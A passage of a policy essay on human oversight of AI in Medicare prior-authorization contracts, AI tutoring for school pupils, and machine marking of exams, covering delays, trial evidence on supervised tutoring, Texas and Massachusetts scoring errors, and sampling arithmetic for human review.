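The same letter cites reports on Medicare Advantage by the health department's inspector general. A 2018 report found that 75% of refusals were overturned on appeal, and a 2026 report put the figure at 95% for post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. Percentages of this kind usually count only the refusals that somebody appealed. If an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 and 75 succeed, the results don't show how many of the other 900 refusals were wrong. The error rate among those may be lower,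 because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies a document that the first reviewer never had. Even so, when most appeals succeed, the insurer should re-examine a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

The evidence on delay is clearer because it comes partly from CMS. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of refusal, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients in Arizona. Another released record mentions a request unanswered for 83 days.

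The University of Washington's medical system reported that ordinary approvals, which used to take three days, were taking 15 to 20, according to Senator Cantwell's office. Urgent approvals, which used to take one day, were taking just as long. Hospitals surveyed by the state hospital association said approvals that used to come within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. CMS's own letters make long delays hard to dispute, although the hospitals want to be rid of the paperwork and the senator who published their figures opposes the programme.

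The companies mostly blamed the rushed start. This is plausible, since CMS launched WISeR six months after announcing it, and Innovaccer's online portal missed even an extended deadline. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. But doctors in Ohio wrote of patients crying in pain while they waited, and a patient in Washington said it took more than two months to overturn an incorrect refusal (HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*).

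A rule that requires human review only for refusals does not cover delays. A patient whose request sits unanswered for weeks goes without the injection, just as if the company had refused it, but no clinician has to look at the case. CMS could close this gap by treating a request as approved once the deadline passes. The companies would then have a strong reason to answer on time, because they earn nothing from approvals. Some inappropriate procedures would get through, so CMS might exclude the riskiest ones from automatic approval.

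The gap would matter more if CMS extended the programme to urgent care. CMS limited the first year to procedures that patients can usually wait for, but according to EFF, a June 2025 planning document listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions.

In the fullest study of WISeR so far, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared how many procedures patients received in the six WISeR states and in the rest of the country, before the programme's launch and during its first six months. Epidural injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other procedures in the programme by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget reports that services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

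Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some patients will have been refused, some will still have been waiting in June, and some doctors will have stopped asking. The study also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization, which reduces use even without AI. CMS reports that in an earlier Medicare programme for certain outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, half-yearly spending fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023.

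### The insurers' reply

Insurers answer that somebody has to question unnecessary treatment, because doctors paid per procedure have a financial reason to do more. On this view, critics who object to how the contractors are paid should object equally to how surgeons are paid. CMS cites estimates that a quarter of American health spending is wasteful, and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Patients in Medicare Advantage received 9.2% fewer such services than patients in traditional Medicare, and CMS thinks wider use of prior authorization is probably a major reason.

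Some plans also say that AI helps their clinicians make decisions and reduces paperwork, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The claim about speed has some support. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a private insurer, reported that in a pilot for hip and knee procedures it could process 88% of requests immediately. If software handles the simple cases that quickly, clinicians should have more time for the difficult ones, unless the insurer then employs fewer clinicians.

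The insurers' strongest evidence comes from an older Medicare programme that required prior authorization for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys. Evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths, even though some patients were refused transport. So an insurer can refuse requests without measurably harming patients. But ambulance journeys differ from pain treatment, and an extra month in pain may never appear in statistics on admissions or deaths. Most importantly, the result supports prior authorization in general but provides little evidence about AI or about paying reviewers a share of the savings. CMS could therefore accept the insurers' argument about waste and still change how it pays the WISeR companies.

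It could also narrow the programme. The services in WISeR cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion nationwide in 2024, and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to chronic wounds, accounted for 83% of that, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Average spending on each skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. That increase is a good reason to have clinicians examine the requests closely, and perhaps a better reason to lower the price, but it does little to justify making people with back pain wait for an injection. Yet the programme covers epidural injections in all six states, while CMS includes skin substitutes only in the states that have a local coverage rule for them.

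## Classroom tools and AI tutoring under a teacher's supervision

CMS can watch its WISeR contractors and withhold their pay. Buyers of classroom tools, such as school districts or, in England, often single schools, usually have much less power over their suppliers. Many American districts cannot properly evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate contracts that protect pupils against bias and breaches of privacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles district paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges. An oversight clause would have helped little, because a bankrupt supplier cannot repair its product and has little money to pay damages. A small buyer protects itself better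 by checking the supplier's accounts and paying in instalments.

American states already regulate school contracts for textbooks and transport, and some now advise districts on buying AI. Bellwether's *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026) finds plenty of safety frameworks for AI tools but little to help schools judge whether the tools work. Districts' own lists of criteria can be very brief on oversight. YC Schools' *Vendor Acquisition*, for example, includes "human oversight in AI-supported decisions" but does not specify who must check what.

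### Checking a worksheet and checking a conversation

A teacher who uses AI to write a worksheet can read it before handing it out. She is in the loop because pupils don't receive the worksheet until she gives it to them, and five minutes of checking covers the whole class. Most teachers who use AI seem to use it this way. In a survey by the NEU, a teachers' union, 76% of respondents used AI, and 61% of these used it to create resources. Governments buy tools of this kind too. The Department for Education's *Project_9906 AI Tools for Education Phase 2* (2025) describes a competition for software that helps teachers assess pupils' progress and give feedback.

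An AI tutor is different because it answers each pupil directly. If 30 pupils each receive 20 replies in a 40-minute lesson, a teacher who had to approve every reply would have four seconds for each and no time to teach. John Nichols, president of the Tutors' Association, which represents tutors in Britain, likewise argues that one teacher could not look at every interaction in detail. A requirement for "a human in the loop" therefore adds little work for worksheets but is close to impossible to meet when a whole class is chatting with software, unless the school hires more people.

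A teacher can still be on the loop, reading alerts and stepping in, or over the loop, deciding in advance which topics the tutor covers and how much help it gives. During homework, she may only be able to be over the loop, since she probably won't see any alerts until morning.

A teacher also has to check more than whether a tutoring reply is true, which is what a doctor checks in a draft note. A correct reply can do harm if it solves the problem that the pupil was supposed to solve, and the pupil is unlikely to complain because a full solution feels like help. A reviewer would therefore have to judge what this pupil was ready to hear, which takes longer than spotting a wrong answer and requires some knowledge of the pupil.

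### England's product safety standards

The most detailed public rules on AI tutors are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England. The department first published them in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive, emotional and social development a year later. They are mainly for developers and suppliers, though schools may use them to compare products.

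Most of the new rules concern the software's own behaviour. By default, an AI tutor should not give final answers or complete worked examples. It should start with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. The teacher has a part at five points:

| Situation | The standards' words | What the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil wants to switch from coaching to a mode that gives full solutions more readily | "create friction, or require teacher approval" | Approves the switch, if the supplier has chosen approval over friction |
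| A pupil reaches the hard time limit | No further use "until reset by a teacher or administrator" | Restores access |
| A pupil needs more time | Teachers can "override hard limits with a recorded rationale" | Extends the session and notes why |
| A pupil seeks harmful content or discloses something worrying | "identify and alert local supervisors" | Responds, or leaves it to the school's safeguarding lead |
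| Ordinary use | Reports on how long each pupil uses the product and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking | Reads the reports and adjusts her teaching |

None of these standards requires the teacher to approve each reply. Only the first can give her a role, and the word "or" lets a supplier leave her out. A product could meet that standard with just a confirmation pop-up for the pupil. A school that wants the teacher to decide should write "require teacher approval" into its contract and delete the alternative.

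The rule on time limits is stricter because the software must stop by itself and cannot restart until a person acts. It also requires a record of the reviewer's reasons, which the European model clauses do not expressly require.

The alerts will work only if they are accurate and somebody reads them. The standards name signs of distress for a product to detect, including mentions of self-harm and sudden use at night, but set no limit on missed cases or false alarms. In a school of 1,000 pupils where ten are in serious distress, a detector that finds nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce about 29 alerts, of which 20 are false. The safeguarding lead could manage 29 alerts in a term but probably not every day. Suppliers must send high-risk alerts within an agreed timescale, but each school has to decide who reads those that arrive late at night.

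Teachers also get only partial information on emotional matters. Products should report how much personal information each pupil shares, without directly disclosing what the pupil wrote. This protects a child who confides something embarrassing about a friend. But a teacher may see the amount rise without knowing whether the pupil is lonely or just chatty, so she needs a way to refer the case to someone who is allowed to read the conversation.

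### Which English rules bind

The standards are guidance, so a supplier does not break the law merely by ignoring them, although some repeat duties under data protection and online safety law. In April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026), the education minister Olivia Bailey said that her department "continues to encourage industry" to comply and was considering a consultation on a certification scheme. Certification would help schools that cannot test a product themselves, provided that the certifier tries out the product, unlike the NHS registry of AI scribes, which only collects suppliers' declarations.

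Schools have a firmer duty because the government's safeguarding guidance is statutory. All English schools and colleges must follow the new edition from 1 September 2026. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, schools must review their filtering and monitoring systems at least once every academic year. A named senior leader carries out the review with the safeguarding lead and IT staff, and the school keeps a record of its filtering checks. The guidance refers schools to the AI product standards for help applying these duties to generative AI.

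The binding part therefore covers harmful content and the monitoring of pupils' safety. A school that lets an AI tutor show pupils a violent video has a problem with its statutory duties, while a school that lets the tutor do all their algebra for them has departed only from advice. This division is understandable, since inspectors can check a filter far more easily than whether a hint came too early. But once a school has vetted a product for safety, too much help is likely to be a much more common failure than harmful content.

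### Buying AI tutors for 450,000 pupils

The British government has begun to make the standards binding on suppliers by refusing to pay those who do not meet them. In January 2026, the Department for Education (2026) announced plans for AI tutoring and £23 million for more than 1,000 schools and colleges to test AI and assistive technology. In April, the government invited companies to bid for contracts to develop tutoring tools for pupils in Years 9 and 10, who are mostly 13 to 15 years old. The tools will cover English, maths, science and modern languages and could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. In its announcement, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, the government promised testing in schools "under teacher supervision" and required every tool to meet the product safety standards.

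Eight suppliers won contracts in June, including Google, the exam company Pearson and the maths platform Eedi. They share £2.88 million equally, according to Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. Each supplier's share is £360,000, which matches the £300,000 the government advertised plus 20% VAT.

These contracts fund research and development. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's tender notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, states that this exempts them from the Procurement Act 2023 and that the government would buy any tutoring tools later, through separate procedures. The government has therefore not yet settled what a teacher must do when schools use these tools regularly.

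The promised supervision may not carry over from classroom trials to homework. Susan Acland-Hood, the Department for Education's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee that she did not expect rows of pupils at screens in class. "This is about out-of-classroom things, such as homework support," she said. A teacher who walks around the room during a trial can notice a pupil who is stuck or copying. If schools then use the same tool for homework, the trial will have tested it under better supervision than most pupils will get.

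The Tutors' Association has a similar worry. Its vice-president, Carl Morris, says there is "no guarantee that an educator will be in the loop" when a child uses a tool, and he rightly distinguishes designing a product with teachers from having one involved in the learning. The association's members also sell the human tutoring that these tools might displace, and the oversight it demands would be very expensive if it meant a tutor for every conversation. The programme is meant for families who cannot afford private tutors, so without it many of these pupils would realistically get no tutoring.

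The choice of schools could also make the results look too good. Each bidder had to bring three or four state schools, at least three of them with an above-average share of pupils on free school meals, and all with adequate inspection results, including for leadership. Keeping new software out of failing schools while it is being tested is sensible, but well-led schools are probably better at answering alerts and reading dashboards. From September 2026, suppliers may also work with schools in more deprived areas or with weaker technology, but only as needed. The government should make sure they do before it relies on teachers' supervision in every school.

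The programme's most useful product for other buyers may be a common standard for AI tutors, which suppliers will help to design. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology will own the standard and share it with the wider market. It is close to the library of ready-made contract annexes that Sanchez-Graells finds missing from the European clauses. The government is also developing national benchmarks with hundreds of teachers to check whether AI models are accurate, safe and suitable for pupils' ages. Those benchmarks test only the software, so the common standard would still need terms for the person who supervises it.

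A workable contract term for AI tutoring on homework could require the teacher to read a small random sample of conversations. A teacher with five classes who reads two conversations per class each week, at three minutes each, would spend half an hour a week and read 380 conversations over a 38-week school year. If one conversation in 20 contains a bad explanation or gives too much away, she will see about 19 of them, enough to notice a pattern and restrict the tool. The sample would do little for pupils whose conversations she does not read. If the school does not reduce her other duties by half an hour a week, she will soon stop reading the sample.

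### American federal money and the "educator-led" principle

The US government influences classroom AI mainly through grants, and its position on oversight has loosened. A 2024 federal guide for developers recommended that AI not make decisions unchecked by educators, according to Education Week (2024). In July 2025, the U.S. Department of Education told grant recipients in a letter that they may spend federal funds on AI-based teaching materials, tutoring, and advice on careers and college, as long as the spending complies with the law that governs each grant.

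The letter also sets out principles for responsible use, the first being that AI should be "educator-led". The State of North Dakota, in a digest for its schools, interprets this to mean that AI supports teachers, tutors, advisers and leaders. The permitted uses include "hybrid models where human tutors are complemented by AI-based learning platforms", as quoted by the law firm King Spry.

Lawyers treat the principles as more than advice. King Spry writes that the Department "mandates" that tools bought with federal money be educator-led and support teachers without replacing them. AALRR's *Dear Colleague Letter Issued by U.S. Department of Education* (2025) tells districts to adhere strictly to the principles and calls the letter a "compliance imperative". That is prudent advice for a client who depends on federal grants, but it seems too strong as a reading of the law, because the Department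 itself calls the letter guidance and ties the lawfulness of spending to existing statutes and regulations.

Even if the principle were binding, it would be easy to satisfy. A district could call its arrangement educator-led whether a tutor reads every message or a teacher chooses a chatbot in August and never checks it again. An auditor would have no way to tell which arrangements are acceptable.

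The U.S. Department of Education could have been more specific in April 2026, but its *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) was not. The document, which took effect on 13 May, establishes AI in education as a priority that the Secretary can attach to competitions for discretionary grants. The Secretary can use it as an absolute priority, which excludes applications that do not address it; as a competitive preference, which earns an application extra points or breaks a tie; or as an invitation, which signals interest but gives no advantage.

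Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, stresses that the department's AI priority is neither a regulation nor a mandate. The priority favours projects such as tutoring and "virtual teaching assistants", but does not require teacher review. If a competition offers five extra points for AI, an AI tutor can therefore earn them with or without a teacher's supervision.

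More than 300 parties commented on the draft. Many asked for safeguards, such as parental consent and checks on how vendors handle data. The Department replied that states and districts are best placed to decide how to ensure safety, and that it "declines to enact requirements at the federal level". One commenter wanted a requirement to document the data, limits and biases of AI used for high-stakes decisions such as grading and placement. The Department believed this would duplicate existing grant rules.

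Its deference to states would be more convincing if states and districts had the necessary skills. Bailey also points out that the priority suits chatbots better than newer systems that act by themselves for hours. Supervising by sampling conversations makes little sense for software that plans a pupil's whole term, because weeks of work may depend on a poor decision by the time a teacher reads about it.

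Federal grants also lack the implicit requirement for human involvement found in Medicare's fees. A school that spends a grant on software loses no funding by leaving out the human tutor, and it has more money left for licences.

### State advice and state law

Pennsylvania's education department advises schools to keep a human "in the loop" when they use AI for grading and discipline, to limit data collection, and to find out who controls the data. The state's *AI in K-12 Education* also advises that AI should support teachers and pupils' learning, not replace them.

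Requiring a human in the loop only for grading and discipline makes sense. A mark or a suspension is a single decision that a person can examine before it takes effect, and a wrong one can follow a pupil for years. An AI tutor gives hundreds of hints, and the next hint can often repair a bad one. However, the guidance does not define the reviewer's task. A teacher who receives a report that a pupil's essay is "92% likely" to be machine-written and signs the punishment form is in the loop, but she would provide a real check only if she talked to the pupil and looked at earlier drafts.

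California and Illinois have gone further by passing laws for community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and vocational courses. California's Assembly Bill 2370 (2024) requires a course's instructor of record to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications to teach it. Illinois's House Bill 1859 (2025) bars colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in place of a faculty member. Instructors may still use AI in their teaching under both laws.

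These laws make sure that somebody is responsible for the course and that students have a person to approach. They also protect teaching jobs, which a legislature may want for its own sake. But they do not require the instructor to read what an AI tutor tells a student. A qualified instructor could set the syllabus, assign 15 weeks of practice with a chatbot and mark the final paper without breaking either law. The laws also do little to guarantee that students get an instructor's attention, because a lecturer with 400 students and an AI assistant counts as a human instructor just as much as one with 20 students.

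More legislation may follow. Bailey counts twelve state bills in 2026 that address replacing teacher-led instruction with digital tools. In New York City, officials withdrew plans for a public high school focused on AI because parents opposed them. This pressure may produce rules before there is enough evidence to justify them.

### What the tutoring trials compared

A government deciding whether to require teachers to supervise AI tutoring needs to know how much pupils learn from the same AI tutor with and without supervision. Most of the best-known trials don't make this comparison.

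In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested software that suggests replies during live online sessions to a human tutor, who decides what to send. They randomly gave some of 900 tutors access and followed 1,800 school pupils. Pupils whose tutors had access were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among pupils of the lower-rated tutors. The researchers estimated the cost at about $20 per tutor a year.

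The trial is good evidence for giving software to tutors, but every pupil had a human tutor, so it does not show what the tutors added to the software. The larger gain among weaker tutors also suggests a possible problem with mandating human oversight. If the software is better than the tutor at choosing the next question, a tutor who often overrides it may make the tutoring worse.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports the trial that most closely resembles compulsory review, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, an AI model that Google adapted for teaching, drafted each message in a maths chat, and an expert tutor revised each draft until satisfied with it. Tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with one or two characters altered. Pupils who had this supervised AI solved 66.2% of new problems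 on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose human tutors wrote their own messages.

The tutors changed or replaced nearly a quarter of the drafts. How strongly this supports review depends on why they did so. Some edits may have prevented a confusing explanation, while others may have put a sound message into the tutor's own style, as doctors do when they edit an AI scribe's notes. To show whether the edits helped, the trial would have needed another group of pupils who received the drafts unedited. The trial was also small and exploratory, and the two companies that ran it have since won contracts in England's tutoring programme. Its results justify a larger trial, but they do not establish whether pupils need a tutor to review every message.

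In two other trials, students used AI without anybody approving its replies. Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor with 194 Harvard physics students in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Each student learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. PYMNTS's *AI May Be the Classroom’s Most Unlikely Ally* also reports this result from a Harvard trial.

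Unsupervised tutoring can evidently work well, at least for a short time with able and motivated adults. But the instructors in the Harvard experiment were over the loop: they wrote the tutor's instructions and gave it worked solutions so that it would make fewer mistakes. A school that gives pupils a general chatbot has not reproduced the experiment. The experiment also covered only a few hours of physics, so it doesn't show whether a 14-year-old who dislikes maths will use the tool to learn or to finish early.

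In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with no AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% better. In a later exam that everyone took without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had never had AI.

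Pupils had apparently come to rely too heavily on the ordinary chatbot. A teacher who watched only their practice scores would have seen great improvement and no reason to intervene, so progress dashboards can be badly misleading. A regular test without AI is a better check and needs no new software.

The results for the hint-giving version support the English rule that tutors should start with hints and hold back full solutions. Teachers prevented most of the harm by deciding in advance how the software should behave, without approving each message. But the large gain during practice did not lead to a better exam result, so a product that meets the standard may avoid harm and still not be worth buying.

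### Testing supervision itself

None of these four trials compares the same AI tutor with and without a teacher's review. The trials also differ in the pupils' age, the subject, the software and the test, so Kestin's large gain without live supervision and LearnLM's smaller gain with it provide no evidence on whether supervision lowers the gain.

A direct test would randomly assign pupils to two versions of the same AI tutor, one that sends replies straight to the pupil with only its built-in limits and one in which a person approves each reply first. A third group could have the cheaper arrangement, in which a teacher reads a sample of replies and responds to alerts. Some weeks later, all pupils would take the same exam without AI. The researchers would also record how long the reviewers spent and which of their edits corrected a mistake.

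Such a trial has to be large, because the benefit of review is likely to be modest. If 60% of pupils passed the exam without review and 65% passed with it, researchers would need about 1,470 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they assigned whole classes, because classmates tend to have similar results. Exam results also wouldn't reveal rare but serious failures, such as a tutor mishandling a disclosure of abuse. Researchers would have to test for these with invented conversations, which can include hundreds of dangerous cases without putting any child at risk.

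England is well placed to run the trial. Each of its eight suppliers must bring schools with at least 500 pupils in the two year groups, about 4,000 pupils in all, which is enough to compare two groups if the suppliers cooperate. A separate £2.5 million fund will support studies of how AI affects the way pupils learn, including whether they hand over their thinking to it (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*). When ministers announced the tutoring plan, experts warned that evidence on AI provision was "in its infancy" (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). The government intends to make successful tools available nationally from 2027, so it would need to start comparing levels of supervision during the present pilots if the results are to influence what it buys.

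## Machine marking of public examinations

A government that buys exam marking can write the amount of human review into the contract as a percentage of answers. Texas sends at least 25% of written answers to human markers, Massachusetts appears to send about 10%, and England in effect requires 100%. This works because an exam answer stays the same once the pupil has handed it in, and a second person can mark it without knowing the first mark, whereas a teacher cannot approve every message in a tutoring conversation.

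### How a scoring engine works

Texas tests more than three million pupils a year in reading with STAAR, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness. A redesign in 2023 gave the tests six to seven times as many written answers, and that December the state began scoring most of them by computer. Cambium Assessment, which built the scoring engine, explains the method in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

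People first mark a sample of answers to each question, about 3,000 according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Software measures features of each answer, such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning, and Cambium fits a model that predicts the human score from these features. Cambium holds back 15% of the answers to test the model.

Another model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a person's, and this estimate is the confidence value. If the engine calculates that a score of 2 is only slightly more probable than a 3, for instance, the confidence value for the 2 will usually be low.

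During the exam season the engine scores every answer. People then score three groups of answers, and their score replaces the engine's:

- a random sample of about 10%
- answers for which the engine's confidence is in the lowest tenth
- unusual answers, such as those full of words the engine did not meet in training, or very short essays with a high score

These markers do not see the engine's score, which protects them from automation bias. Cambium also uses part of the random sample to retrain the engine on the current year's answers, then rescores everything with the new version. Because both versions flag answers for human scoring, people scored 28.2% of about 9.7 million answers in spring 2024.

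No person sees the essays that the engine automatically scores as zero. These are essays of fewer than nine words, essays that consist mostly of text copied from the question or passage, and a few other kinds. In spring 2024 they made up about 10% of all essays, or some 320,000. Most of the zeros are probably right, since eight words are too few for much of an essay. But the random sample leaves these essays out, so the human markers could not notice if the copying detector went wrong. A contract that includes a 10% human check should specify that the sample comes from all the answers.

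### How often markers agree

Two people who mark the same answer often disagree, so the engine's rate of agreement with human markers means little unless it is compared with how often human markers agree with each other. In the Texas random sample, two people gave the same score to short answers worth one or two points 84.8% of the time, and the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time.

Essays are harder for both people and the engine to mark. Markers give each essay a score from 0 to 3 for its ideas. Two people agreed on that score 64% of the time, averaged over the eight essay questions. The two models that the engine combines matched a person 66% and 69% of the time.

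This does not make the engine more accurate than a person. It has learned to predict the score a typical marker would give, so it lacks the quirks that make two people differ, but it will reproduce any prejudice that most markers share. A former Texas marker told The Austin Chronicle that he doubted the engine could fairly score a pupil with an unusually flowery style, and it could misjudge such pupils even if its average agreement with human markers were high. A pupil's final score for ideas runs from 0 to 6, and the engine's total differed from the human one by two points or more in 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the question. Cambium had no comparable figure for how often two separate pairs of people differed by that much.

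The confidence value seems to pick out the answers worth having a person review. The engine did slightly better than a second person on a random answer, but clearly worse on the short answers it flagged as low-confidence. On those, its agreement with people fell to 72.5%, while two people still agreed 78.9% of the time.

The savings are large, though the published figures conflict. The Texas education agency, quoted in KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), said that marking everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it saved about $9.8 million net between 2023 and 2024 by hiring almost 10,000 fewer markers than the roughly 15,000 it had hired before. The Texas Tribune had earlier reported a fall from 6,000 temporary markers to fewer than 2,000.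 Both are cuts of about two-thirds.

### What rescoring in Texas found

Texas school districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. The score cannot fall, and they pay $50 only if it stays the same. They made 2,758 such requests about written reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about one for every five requests, KSAT reports.

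These results are weaker evidence against the engine than they look, though many districts see them as proof that it marks badly. One reason is that human markers had given 42% of the scores that rose, although they score only a little over a quarter of all answers. Human markers also receive the hardest answers, so their larger share of raised scores does not show that they mark worse than the engine.

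If rescoring can only raise a score, some scores will also rise simply because markers disagree. Suppose two equally careful markers agree on 64% of essays, and the second gives the higher score in half of the remaining cases. A fresh reading would then raise 18% of the scores, even if the first marker had made no identifiable mistake. The Texas rate is not far above this, though the comparison is rough because a test contains several written answers and districts send in the tests they expect to rise. A Texas court made a similar point in 2025 when it ruled against districts that had sued over the scoring. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) quotes the court as holding that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

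The agency's general explanation, that judgements of writing vary, does not easily account for the third-grade test results of 2025, although it fits the overall figures much better. Dallas submitted about 450 of the tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that people rescored. Unless the districts chose their cases extraordinarily well, something was wrong with the original scoring, whether by the engine or by people.

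The effects on pupils can be serious. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven pupils moved from failing their English exam to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class.

But a pupil's chance of a rescore depends heavily on the district. The school's principal doubted that its mostly low-income parents would risk $50. The North East district in San Antonio requested no rescores in 2026 after concluding that they would not improve its scores or school ratings, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). A district that requests rescores to protect its ratings may overlook a pupil whose result matters to her but would not affect those ratings.

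Texas reduced this problem in 2026 by automatically rescoring reading tests within one point of the next performance level. In the Northside district, this affected 23% of tests in grades 3 to 8. It is a sensible use of markers' time, because a single point changes the result for these pupils and nobody has to pay a fee. It does little to correct large errors, though, because a pupil who gets 0 for an essay that deserves 6 may score too far below the next level to qualify for the rescore.

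### The Massachusetts error and the arithmetic of sampling

In 2025, Massachusetts's contractor, Cognia, used AI to score essays in the state's MCAS tests, and a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The errors affected 145 districts, an average of nearly ten essays per district, although the state put the average at one or two pupils.

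ClassCloud reports that a third-grade teacher in Lowell found the problem in mid-July, when she noticed that some of the preliminary scores looked wrong. The district's assistant superintendent then re-marked the essays and thought that one scored 0 out of 7 deserved a 6. Cognia investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches. The matter was settled in early August.

Kang, a critic of the system, writes in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays* that people read only 10% of the essays. If the figure is right and the essays were chosen at random, a pupil whose essay was wrongly marked had a 10% chance that a person would read it.

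A fault that affects many pupils is much easier to find. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any one answer, so if 20 answers are faulty, it has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of missing them all and an 88% chance of including at least one. The table gives the same calculation for other samples.

| Wrongly marked answers | 5% sample | 10% sample | 25% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
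| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking a modest sample of essays is therefore an inexpensive way to look for systematic faults, but it does little to protect individual pupils. Raising the sample from 10% to 25% costs two and a half times as much and still leaves three out of four essays with isolated errors unread. The pupils who wrote those essays have to rely on an appeal, so the contract should let schools see the marked essays before the results become final and should prohibit charging families for a second opinion. Massachusetts gives districts a period each year to report discrepancies, which is how the Lowell teacher's complaint reached Cognia.

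The calculation also makes the Massachusetts case more troubling. If people had read a random 10% sample, they would have seen about 140 of the 1,400 faulty essays. Yet a teacher, rather than a marker, raised the alarm. Either the sample was not random, or markers read dozens of wrongly scored essays without recognising a fault.

The second explanation is quite plausible, because markers disagree so often. A 10% sample of the 750,000 essays would contain 75,000. If the two marks differed on a third of these, roughly as they do for ideas in Texas, Cognia would have had 25,000 disagreements to review, and only about one in 180 would have involved the 140 faulty essays. Anyone looking for large gaps between marks would have noticed some of the faulty essays, since two competent markers rarely give the same essay 0 and 6.

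A person can reread a wrongly marked answer without discovering the fault that caused the error. If staff follow up only half of the wrong marks in a 10% sample, the chance of finding a fault that affects 20 answers falls from 88% to 64%. A contract should therefore specify both how many answers get a second read and what happens afterwards. It could require the contractor to investigate every gap of four points or more within two days, and to look for what those essays have in common before it releases any results. The Texas education agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine stops matching human scores closely enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers.

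### England's insistence on a human marker

Ofqual, the English exams regulator whose algorithm caused the 2020 grading dispute, does not accept sampling as a substitute for human marking. In January, Ofqual (2026) confirmed that exam boards may not use AI as the only means of awarding marks, because its regulations require a human judgement. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

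Ofqual updated its approach to AI in mid-2026, and the ban seems to remain in place. RM, which is adding AI marking to its exam platform, welcomed the update but noted that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow (RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*). The Texas system would presumably break the English rule, since software alone marks about 72% of the answers. It would also be hard to reconcile with Pennsylvania's advice to keep a human in the loop for grading.

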